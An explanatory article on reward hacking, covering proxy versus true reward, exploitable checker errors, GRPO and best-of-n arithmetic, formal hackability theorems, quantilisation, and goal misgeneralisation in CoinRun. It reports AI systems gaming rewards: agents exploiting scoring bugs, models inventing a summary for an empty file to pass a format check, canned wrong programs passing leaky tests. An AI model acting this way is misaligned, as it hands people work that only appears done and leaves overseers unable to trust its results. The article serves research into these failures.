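# How optimisation exploits a proxy reward that is unreliable everywhere or only on some tasks

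## Proxy rewards, true goals and the ways a proxy can go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a system responds to a task, a scoring procedure turns the response into a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the system a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a task a probability. The number that training maximises is the proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward (also called the gold or oracle reward), the score the designers would give if they could examine every response with unlimited care. Gaining proxy reward through behaviour that leaves the true reward unchanged or lowers it is usually called reward hacking.

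Almost every proxy contains errors, and many of them do little damage. The damage depends largely on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it, whether it can distinguish which tasks are affected, and how much reward it can earn on those tasks by doing them as intended.

Suppose a company wants a model to repair software. The repaired code should fix the reported fault, break nothing else and make sense to the next programmer. Nobody can check millions of attempts for all of this, so engineers write a test suite, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Code scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The model is the policy, the test score is the proxy reward, and a careful reviewer's verdict would come close to the true reward. The task distribution is the mix of repair jobs the model trains on.

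A proxy reward can differ widely from the true reward. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for a benchmark of real bug reports. Roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. Some rejected patches failed to fix the fault or broke other code. Others were only badly written, and that part of the gap comes from a missing requirement, because the tests were not designed to measure style. METR did no training against these tests, so the study measures the gap between the proxy and the true reward before any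 policy has exploited it.

A test suite can make two kinds of error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on finding faults in automatic checkers, gives the standard definitions. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 40 right and 60 wrong, and the tests pass 38 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is 12/60, or 20%, and the false negative rate is 2/40, or 5%.

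METR's "half" is the share of *accepted* patches that a reviewer would turn down, which differs from both of these rates. In the example, it is 12 out of 50, or 24%. The share changes with the policy even when the checker stays the same. If only 20 of the 100 programs were right, the same two rates would leave 16 wrong programs among 35 accepted, or nearly half.

### Three meanings of "the proxy degrades"

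A proxy can fail on only some tasks. For example, the tests for a date-handling function might omit leap years while the tests for every other function are thorough. A wrong program can then earn a reward only on the date task.

A proxy can also fail on some kinds of answer, whatever the task. For example, if the test software records a pass whenever a program quits early without an error message, a program that quits early gets full marks on sorting, dates and every other task.

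A proxy can also go wrong without changing, when the policy moves to answers that the proxy was not fitted to judge. This happens mostly with learned scorers, such as reward models, which are networks that developers train to predict which of two answers people prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where surface features dominate the score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one language-model checker, working without an answer key, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. The comparison took place outside reinforcement learning, so it is indirect evidence about what happens within a single training run.

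Researchers can test for these failures separately. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) shifted the prompts, the responses, or both, and measured a reward model's accuracy each time. Accuracy on ordinary prompts and responses does not measure accuracy in any of the shifted cases.

### Random and exploitable errors, on all tasks or on some

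Errors in a proxy reward differ in where they occur and in whether a policy can bring them about. The chance of a random error may depend on whether the answer is right, but not on the task or on anything else about the answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) contrasts these random flips, which earlier work usually assumed, with systematic errors that a model may learn to trigger or avoid. An exploitable error is a wrong acceptance that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Together, the two distinctions give four cases.

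| | Random error | Exploitable error |
|---|---|---|
| **On all tasks** | A faulty logging system reverses one verdict in ten, whatever the program | A language-model judge approves a response that consists of a single colon, whatever the question |
| **On some tasks** | The same fault affects only the tasks that run on one unreliable server | The tests for the date function pass the same leap-year bug every time |

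The colon example is real, and Gupta and Joshi take it from work on judges used as rewards. The leap-year bug is invented, but bugs like it are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Such tests accept that solution on every attempt, so the error never averages out.

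In the cell for random errors on some tasks, "random" has a looser meaning, because an error confined to one server depends on the task. An error counts as random there if, within an affected task, the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the program is correct. Some experiments are borderline. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the experimenters reversed the rewards for whole questions. They chose the questions at random, but on each one every wrong answer scored and every right answer failed, so a policy that could recognise those questions could exploit the reversal.

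Some proxies have exploitable errors on all tasks, such as language-model judges that overrate stock phrases. Others have exploitable errors only on some tasks, such as leaky test suites, coding environments with planted loopholes, and a game that rewards the wrong thing in a few situations. A reward model can change categories during training if its errors look like noise on familiar answers but follow a pattern on new ones.

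Many errors fit none of the four cells. A checker that compares text character by character may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". This error is systematic because it depends on the answer's format, but it denies reward to right answers without rewarding wrong ones. A mistake in the answer key does reward a wrong answer, but only a policy that tends to produce that particular answer can benefit from it.

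### How selection and training apply pressure

An error in a proxy reward has no effect until some process favours high-scoring answers. The simplest such process is best-of-n selection, which involves no training and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the proxy ranks above everything else, best-of-16 returns a flawed answer about 15% of the time and best-of-100 about 63% of the time.

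In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) calculates exact results for a case with only five possible answers. The starting policy earns an average true reward of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. One proxy overrates the two rarest answers, which are both poor. As the number of samples, n, grows, true reward first rises to about 0.68 (at n = 8, from the probabilities Wahi gives) and then falls towards 0.10, because a large enough sample nearly always includes the rare answer the proxy overrates most. A second proxy overrates the most common answer, which is worthless. With this proxy, true reward falls from the start, to about 0.18 with two samples, so optimisation can do harm even when the policy stays close to its starting point. Wahi also notes that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount doesn't harm selection, since the ranking stays correct.

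Reinforcement learning changes the policy. For language models a common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in training a mathematics model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses and the proxy scores them. Each response then receives an advantage:

*Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

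Here *rᵢ* is the proxy reward of response *i*. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If all responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. (In practice programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose the model writes eight programs for the date function. One is correct, one has the leap-year bug, and six fail outright. The first two pass the leaky tests. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so a passing program gets a normalised reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and a failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. With tests that caught the bug, the mean would be 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.331.

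| Program | Advantage with the leaky tests | Advantage with sound tests |
|---|---|---|
| The right program | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| The program with the leap-year bug | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| Each of the six other programs | −0.58 | −0.38 |

One wrong acceptance turns a push against the buggy program into a strong push towards it, and weakens the push towards the right one by about a third. Random errors would spread wrong acceptances evenly over all wrong programs, so none would gain on the others. But the leap-year bug gets an advantage whenever it appears, and each time it becomes a little more likely to appear again. The formula also gives a lone success on a hard task a larger advantage than one of many successes on an easy task, which affects where exploitation begins.

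The exact numbers depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a different training objective, points out for GRPO in general. The calculation above divides the sum of squared deviations by eight. Dividing by seven, as statisticians often do for samples, gives +1.62 and −0.54 with the leaky tests. Group sizes also vary. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy test results as reward, used eight responses per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

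Researchers use KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence to measure how much optimisation has changed a policy's response probabilities. They sample responses from the new policy, divide each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the new policy often produces something that the starting policy almost never did. If optimisation raises one answer's probability from 1% to 50% and shrinks all the others in proportion, the KL divergence is about 1.6 using natural logarithms.

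For best-of-n, the usual formula for this distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines and Wahi uses as an upper bound. It gives 0.64 for four samples, 1.84 for 16 and 5.9 for a thousand. In GRPO, designers can limit movement directly by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the objective. *DeepSeekMath* set that multiple to 0.04, and *Rate or Fate?* set it to zero to isolate the effect of the rewards.

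KL divergence alone is a poor guide to harm. Wahi constructs a case with three answers, one of which the proxy overrates. One policy moves away from the overrated answer, giving it a probability of 15% at a KL divergence of 0.28. Another gives it a probability of 40% at a divergence of only 0.013.

### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the term. It calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Its example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no change in which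 rooms are cleaned can raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. The definition counts every harmful change of policy, however unlikely optimisation is to produce it, so hardly any useful proxy is unhackable.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and counts optimisation as hacking only if it ends with less true reward than that base policy earned. For example, a coding model might solve 30% of its tasks honestly before training, and afterwards solve 35% honestly and cheat on the rest. By this definition it has not hacked its reward, because it earns more true reward than it did before training, although most people who read its code would say that it had.

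Writers also disagree about whether *reward hacking* describes training or a finished model's behaviour. It can mean that training reinforced behaviour that a flawed reward function scored too highly. It can also mean that a finished model cheats on a task someone has given it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* uses the term in this second sense, for agents that exploit bugs in the scoring code of METR's own test tasks. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls the first misspecified-reward exploitation and the second task gaming, and argues for keeping the old name only for the first. Either can occur without the other. A model that learns to flatter because a reward model overvalues flattery has exploited its training reward without cheating on any stated task. Experimenters have also produced models that game tests after training in which every outcome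 label was correct.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, separate the two phenomena by studying only what models do at deployment. In one of their tasks, a model must summarise several articles, but one file is empty. The model games the task if it invents a summary for the empty file that passes the format check. They compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, and found that gaming rates were 32% to 170% higher after the training. This links the two phenomena but doesn't settle the cause. The models may have cheated successfully during training, or they may have carried over habits from honest work.

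The essay concedes that its distinction would be less clear for a model that pursued reward as a goal in itself, because such a model would treat its own training as another task to game. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes more finely between exploiting learned rewards, exploiting test suites, exploiting the surrounding software and neglecting whatever nobody measures. It warns against combining these into one rate. A high rate of cheating on an evaluation therefore does not by itself show that the training reward was faulty. Showing that requires examining the reward function and its effect in training.

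## Why the same average error can cost little or a great deal

Engineers usually judge a reward function by its average error on a sample of responses. The average doesn't show where the errors lie, so the same training method can produce a good policy with one proxy and a worthless policy with another that has the same average error. Simple arithmetic shows why. The theorems in this area mostly generalise this arithmetic, each under its own assumptions.

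### Two proxies with the same mean squared error

A simple example has a single prompt and a true reward that runs from 0 to 1. The starting policy's answers have true rewards spread evenly over that range. A proxy's mean squared error is the squared difference between the proxy reward and the true reward, averaged over the starting policy's answers.

A blurry proxy is off by 0.1 on every answer, too high on some and too low on others, so its mean squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. A loophole proxy scores 99% of answers exactly right. The other 1% are worthless, but the proxy gives them full marks because they share some feature, perhaps a stock phrase. Each of those errors has size 1, so the mean squared error is again 0.01 × 1² = 0.01.

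Suppose a policy maximises the blurry proxy by choosing answer *a*, although answer *b* is truly the best. The proxy overrates *a* by at most 0.1 and underrates *b* by at most 0.1, so the true reward of *a* is at most 0.2 below that of *b*. For example, an answer worth 0.71 might score 0.81 and beat an answer worth 0.90 that scored 0.80. This limit holds however the policy found *a*, so no amount of optimisation can make the loss larger than 0.2.

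The answers that the loophole proxy scores highest are worthless, so a policy that maximises it gets a true reward of 0 when nearly 1 was available. Yet this proxy has a lower mean absolute error than the blurry one, 0.01 against 0.1.

The blurry proxy is convenient for theory but matches known failures poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider assuming that the observed reward is always within a small distance of the true one, but reject this because all of their own examples violate it. In one, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. *Correlated Proxies* also rejects the assumption, because in many realistic cases the proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some situations.

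### Why no imperfect proxy is completely safe

Optimising even the blurry proxy can lose 0.2 in true reward, and Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy can do some harm. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If policies may choose between actions at random, in any proportions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score, which leaves nothing to learn from.

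A case with three answers shows why the condition is so strict.

| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The proxy puts the three answers in the right order, but it can still misrank policies that mix them. Switching from a policy that always gives B to one that gives A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time raises the proxy reward from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the true reward from 0.60 to 0.55. A policy's expected reward is a weighted average, so a proxy that ranks every mixture correctly must get the relative distances between the answers' rewards right as well as their order. Skalse and colleagues also show that the problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum, or among nearly deterministic ones, because both groups still contain small regions of mixtures where the rankings conflict.

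For a finite list of policies, by contrast, some proxy exists that is informative, ranks the policies differently from the true reward, and is still unhackable. An example is the cleaning robot that earns reward only for the attic and the bedroom, as long as it either cleans a room or doesn't. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in this second theorem, which fails when the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on one line. Suppose three policies differ only in whether they clean the attic on no days, half of all days or every day. Any reward function must rank them in that order, rank them in reverse, or tie all three. An informative proxy that disagrees with the true reward therefore reverses every comparison. The same paper extends the impossibility result to learned world models, which predict how an environment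 will respond to an agent's actions, and finds that the result for finite lists does not carry over to them.

These theorems concern only rankings. They class both the blurry proxy and the loophole proxy as hackable, although optimising one can lose 0.2 of the true reward and optimising the other can lose all of it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, and suggest that later work count a conflict only if the difference in true reward exceeds some threshold. To estimate the size of the loss, a theory has to include how far the policy moves.

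### How movement away from the starting policy limits the damage

Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, π(y) for the trained policy's probability, and e(y) for the proxy's error on that answer. The trained policy's average error is then

*Σ π(y) |e(y)| = Σ π₀(y) × [π(y)/π₀(y)] × |e(y)| ≤ W × ε*

The density ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is how many times more likely training has made an answer y. W is its largest value over all answers, and ε is the mean absolute error under the starting policy. The trained policy's true reward is therefore at least its proxy reward minus Wε. The starting policy's proxy reward also differs from its true reward by at most ε. So if training has not lowered the proxy reward, it can have lowered the true reward by at most (W + 1)ε.

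In best-of-n selection, an answer can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, so its probability can grow at most n-fold, and W is at most n. With the loophole proxy, best-of-n returns a worthless answer whenever the samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Samples | Chance of a loophole answer | True reward, loophole proxy | True reward, blurry proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
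| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.82 | at least 0.71 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 | at least 0.79 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 | at least 0.80 |

When the sample contains no loophole answer, the best of n honest answers has an average true reward of n/(n + 1). Selecting with the blurry proxy lowers that average by at most 0.2. With ten samples, the bound Wε is 10%, just above the actual 9.6%, but with a hundred samples it is 100% and gives no protection.

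At ten samples, the loophole proxy may well be the better of the two. It ranks all answers correctly except the rare bad ones, and true reward is at its peak. An engineer who tested both proxies with mild selection could reasonably prefer it, and would discover the problem only by selecting harder. Experimenters have measured the same rise and fall in true reward with learned reward models.

Reducing the average error delays the collapse but does not prevent it. Suppose only one answer in a million exploits the loophole. The mean squared error falls to 0.000001, and best-of-n now needs about 690,000 samples for an even chance of returning a worthless answer. But fully optimising the proxy still gives as bad a result as before. Reinforcement learning may also reach that result with far fewer samples, because it reinforces an answer that exploits the loophole once it has found one.

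A small average error can rule out large individual errors if the starting policy gives every possible answer a probability of at least p. No single error can then be larger than √(mean squared error/p). With p = 1% and a mean squared error of 0.000001, every error is at most 0.01, so the proxy must be blurry. But a language model gives most possible answers a probability so close to zero that this limit is useless. A policy's regret is the difference between the best achievable true reward and the true reward it earns. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) examines how a learned reward's error relates to the resulting regret, and its subtitle is "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret".

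### What a correlation with the true reward guarantees

The largest density ratio is a crude measure, since a single answer can determine it. *Correlated Proxies* uses an average instead. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the density ratio averaged over what the trained policy does, minus 1. The paper writes r for the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the base policy, which is usually the starting policy. For any r above zero, its main theorem is

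*true gain/σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]*

Both gains count from the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy.

The proof splits the proxy reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder, either of which optimisation can raise. With both rewards on a common scale, the remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that, as the policy moves, the remainder's average can rise by at most its standard deviation multiplied by √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come with a gain in true reward.

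The loophole proxy has a correlation of 0.94 with the true reward, which most people would consider excellent. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter guarantee from the same assumption. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy and find the one that is worst for a given policy. Dividing each probability by its value under the base policy lets them write the problem as an average over the base policy's behaviour, and the solution has a closed form. With G for the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

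*σ × [r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)]*

Training then maximises this worst case instead of the proxy. Both formulas give the following results for the loophole proxy, starting from a true reward of 0.495.

| Policy | Actual change in true reward | Guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* | Guarantee of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | +0.16 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Best of 10 | +0.33 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
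| Best of 100 | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Always a loophole answer | −0.50 | −0.51 | −0.50 |

Both formulas guarantee a gain at ten samples but not at a hundred. In the bottom row, the actual result equals the worst case. For a policy that always gives loophole answers, no true reward with the same mean, spread and correlation could give a worse result than the true reward in this example.

Using χ² instead of KL divergence matters when the exploited answer was rare at the start. In the earlier example, where an answer rises from 1% to 50%, KL divergence is 1.6 and χ² is about 24. If the answer instead starts at one in a million and rises to 50%, KL divergence is only 6.2, but χ² is about 250,000. A χ² penalty is therefore much larger for policies that have learned to give answers the starting policy almost never gave.

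The guarantees cover only behaviour that the base policy sometimes produces. The correlation gives no information about behaviour it never produces, and Liu and colleagues note that the worst-case reward for such behaviour can be arbitrarily bad. In theory the penalty becomes infinite there, but a network has to estimate the density ratios. They found that policies trained by the method in *Correlated Proxies* still produced some of this behaviour because the network had received too little training. More training reduced the problem.

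A guarantee can also be too cautious to be useful. For every r between 0 and 1, *Correlated Proxies* constructs an environment in which some policy improves on the base policy in both true and proxy reward, yet the lower bound never rises above zero. Optimising the bound would then avoid harm by keeping the base policy.

For agents that act over many steps, the effect of a penalty also depends on which distribution it covers, because small changes in each action can add up to a very different course of events. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy favours cheaper treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time resembles the base policy action by action but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that no penalty of the usual kind on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. It recommends penalising changes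 in the policy's occupancy, which is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. In the simulator, true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the base policy and −599 after training without a penalty. The best χ² penalty on actions gave −74.8, and the best one on occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

In the one language-model test, the two kinds of penalty coincide because each episode ends after a single response. Training on a small reward model without a penalty lowered the score on a larger reward model from 16.37 to 9.16. The score was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. With five training runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.27 for KL, the difference of 0.13 between them is too small to show reliably which is better.

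Both methods also need a value for r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Liu and colleagues note that *Correlated Proxies* chose its settings using the true reward, which a designer would not have. They instead tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for a traffic simulator to 0.9 for the glucose simulator. They report competitive true rewards and better worst-case returns than the earlier method, as one would expect of policies trained for worst-case return. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did better on worst cases built from those features, but its performance dropped when the true reward used features absent from training.

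### A few corrupted states, and choosing at random near the top

Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward is exact in most states and may be wrong by any amount in a few, which fits the loophole proxy. They first show that some such assumption is necessary. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which a true reward of R becomes 1 − R and the corruption changes so that all observations stay the same. An agent must behave identically in both worlds, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The household robot, for example, can't tell whether the reward for standing in the shower is false and the reward for baking cakes real, or the reverse.

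Next they limit the corruption to at most q states and make the environment easy, in that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. An agent that maximises observed reward can still fail almost completely. With two corrupt states among a thousand risky ones, its average regret can be as high as 0.999. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward can do just as badly. It has no information about which states are corrupt, so it settles on the state that looks best, which may be one of the two.

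Their remedy, taken from Taylor (2016), is quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. The best threshold is then 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968. The theorem assumes that true rewards are distributed at least as favourably as if they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so at least about 32 states clear the threshold. At most one of them is corrupt. Even if its true reward is 0, the agent earns at least 0.968 × 31/32 ≈ 0.94 on average, so its regret is at most about 0.06. The bound rises to 0.19 with 1% of states corrupt and 0.53 with 10%.

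Quantilisation works by capping the density ratio. A policy that picks at random from the top tenth of the starting policy's answers makes no answer more than ten times as likely as before. With the loophole proxy, this policy returns a worthless answer 10% of the time and gets a true reward of 0.86, slightly above the peak for best-of-n. More computing power doesn't change the true reward, because the policy still picks at random from the whole top tenth instead of favouring the highest-scoring answers.

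Everitt and colleagues remark that randomising would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random. It helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones an optimiser prefers. The kind of randomness also matters, because an agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one can still spend nearly all its time in a corrupt state if that state looks best and most actions lead to it.

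The bound depends on many states having truly high rewards. If only 20 states in a thousand do and ten others falsely appear to, a random choice from the top 30 lands on a false one a third of the time. Most real environments also don't let an agent collect reward by staying in one place. The general version of the method handles this, but its bound may be much weaker, and it requires an estimate of the value of every fixed policy. Everitt and colleagues describe this version as unsuitable for practical use.

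Another option is to give the agent better information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the reward it observes there is too high, it has nothing to check it against. A robot that could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower might discover the error. The agent can learn the true reward if it can observe each state's reward from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt, because a majority vote is then always right. With one corrupt state, three are enough. This assumes that the corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. If a supervisor misjudges showers wherever the robot asks, every answer will be wrong in the same way, and so will the majority vote.

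### The same error rate on a hundred tasks

A policy trained on many tasks may or may not be able to tell which of them have the faulty reward. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and an honest attempt has the same probability of success on each. The checker accepts all right answers and rejects wrong answers from honest attempts. The policy can also submit a canned wrong answer, such as a program that quits at once, which the checker accepts 10% of the time on average. In one version, the canned answer has a 10% chance of being accepted on every task. In another, the checker always accepts it on ten tasks and never on the other ninety. An auditor who submitted the canned answer once for each task would count about ten acceptances in either version.

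| Honest success | Where the canned answer passes | Strategy with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% chance on all tasks | Honest everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | Ten tasks, which the policy cannot recognise | Honest everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | Ten tasks, which the policy can recognise | Canned answer on the ten | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 10% chance on all tasks | Canned answer everywhere | 0.10 | 0 |
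| 5% | Ten tasks, which the policy cannot recognise | Canned answer everywhere | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5% | Ten tasks, which the policy can recognise | Canned answer on the ten | 0.145 | 0.045 |

When honest work succeeds 50% of the time, cheating earns more reward than honest work only if the errors are concentrated in certain tasks and the policy can recognise those tasks. A policy that can't tell the tasks apart has to use the canned answer equally often on all of them. Training on the ten faulty tasks makes that answer more likely and training on the other ninety makes it less likely. The second effect is larger because the canned answer earns 0.10 on average, while honest work earns 0.50.

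At 5% honest success, the canned answer earns more proxy reward than honest work even for a policy that cannot tell which tasks are faulty, and all true reward disappears. A policy that can identify the ten faulty tasks cheats only on those and works honestly on the rest, so it keeps most of the little true reward there was. Recognising the faulty tasks therefore limits cheating here, whereas it increased cheating in the previous setting.

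A policy can usually recognise faulty tasks only imperfectly. Suppose a visible cue, such as a particular file format, marks 20 tasks, and eight of them are faulty. Cheating whenever the cue appears succeeds 40% of the time, so it is worthwhile only if honest work succeeds less often. The harder the tasks are, the less reliable the cue has to be for cheating to be worthwhile.

The collapse at 5% depends on the checker accepting the canned answer more readily than a wrong answer from an honest attempt. If every wrong answer had the same 10% chance of being accepted, honest work would earn an average of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, against 0.10 for the canned answer. When errors are purely random, honest work earns more as long as the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The difference between these two rates is called Youden's index.

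These comparisons are between finished strategies, but a policy in training must produce the canned answer before training can reinforce it. If the starting policy submits it once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts contains it less than 1% of the time. Under GRPO, the canned answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only success among the eight, but only +0.77 if four of the other attempts succeed honestly. On a faulty task with 5% honest success, the other seven attempts all fail about 70% of the time, so the canned answer usually gets the larger advantage when it first appears.

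## Game and simulator agents that learned from mostly reliable signals

In a game or simulator, researchers can calculate the true reward exactly and change one feature of a task at a time. Such experiments have studied two easily confused situations. In the first, the training reward is correct, but the agent learns to follow a feature of the environment that usually leads to the reward. In the second, the reward itself is wrong.

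### A coin that was always at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen.

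In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but usually went straight past the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

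The reward function was correct throughout. It gave 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, so an agent that ran past the coin received nothing. This differs from reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly on a faulty reward, because these agents scored badly on the reward they had trained on. The proxy was the goal they had learned, which was to go right. On every training level, going right and getting the coin led to the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents in this position to learn whichever goal is simpler or gives more frequent feedback.

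An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, because it often lies on the route. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Their agents collected the real coin slightly more often than that, so it may have influenced them somewhat. Other evidence suggests that any influence was small. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues scored the game differently in *CoinRun* (2023). Their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, against 55.5% for a policy that just ran and jumped to the right. They think the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles could explain the difference.

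"Go right" only describes the agent's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues tested whether its goal was to reach the end wall. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, an actor with the same goal would still have stopped there. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so the actor and the critic had learned different proxies from the same correct reward.

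### How much variation in training is enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly on some levels. Doing this on just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it on more helped further. An agent that ran to the end of these levels usually earned nothing. Because the coin was visible, a policy could learn to turn aside for it without losing any reward on other levels. Recognising a few unusual tasks made the intended behaviour possible here, whereas it made cheating possible in the earlier calculation with a hundred tasks.

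Small variations on every level can also be enough. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept heading for the corner when they moved the cheese. Placing the cheese at random in a small region around the corner helped, but the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

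A proxy goal can also form when training contains evidence against it. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses it when monsters catch it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters nearby, and they learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, they destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. In training they had earned reward for apples and never for shields, but situations without monsters had been too rare to correct this behaviour. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met enough of those situations to behave correctly.

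Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal after training. Their algorithm compared images from 50 new levels with images from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them, and further training on the chosen reward raised the success rate to 71.7%. The agent received no actual reward on the new levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so others cannot easily check the result.

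### Why average reward can ignore rare levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how rare distinguishing levels can be before training fails. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal there can reduce the true reward the agent receives. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and the distinguishing levels are those with the cheese elsewhere.

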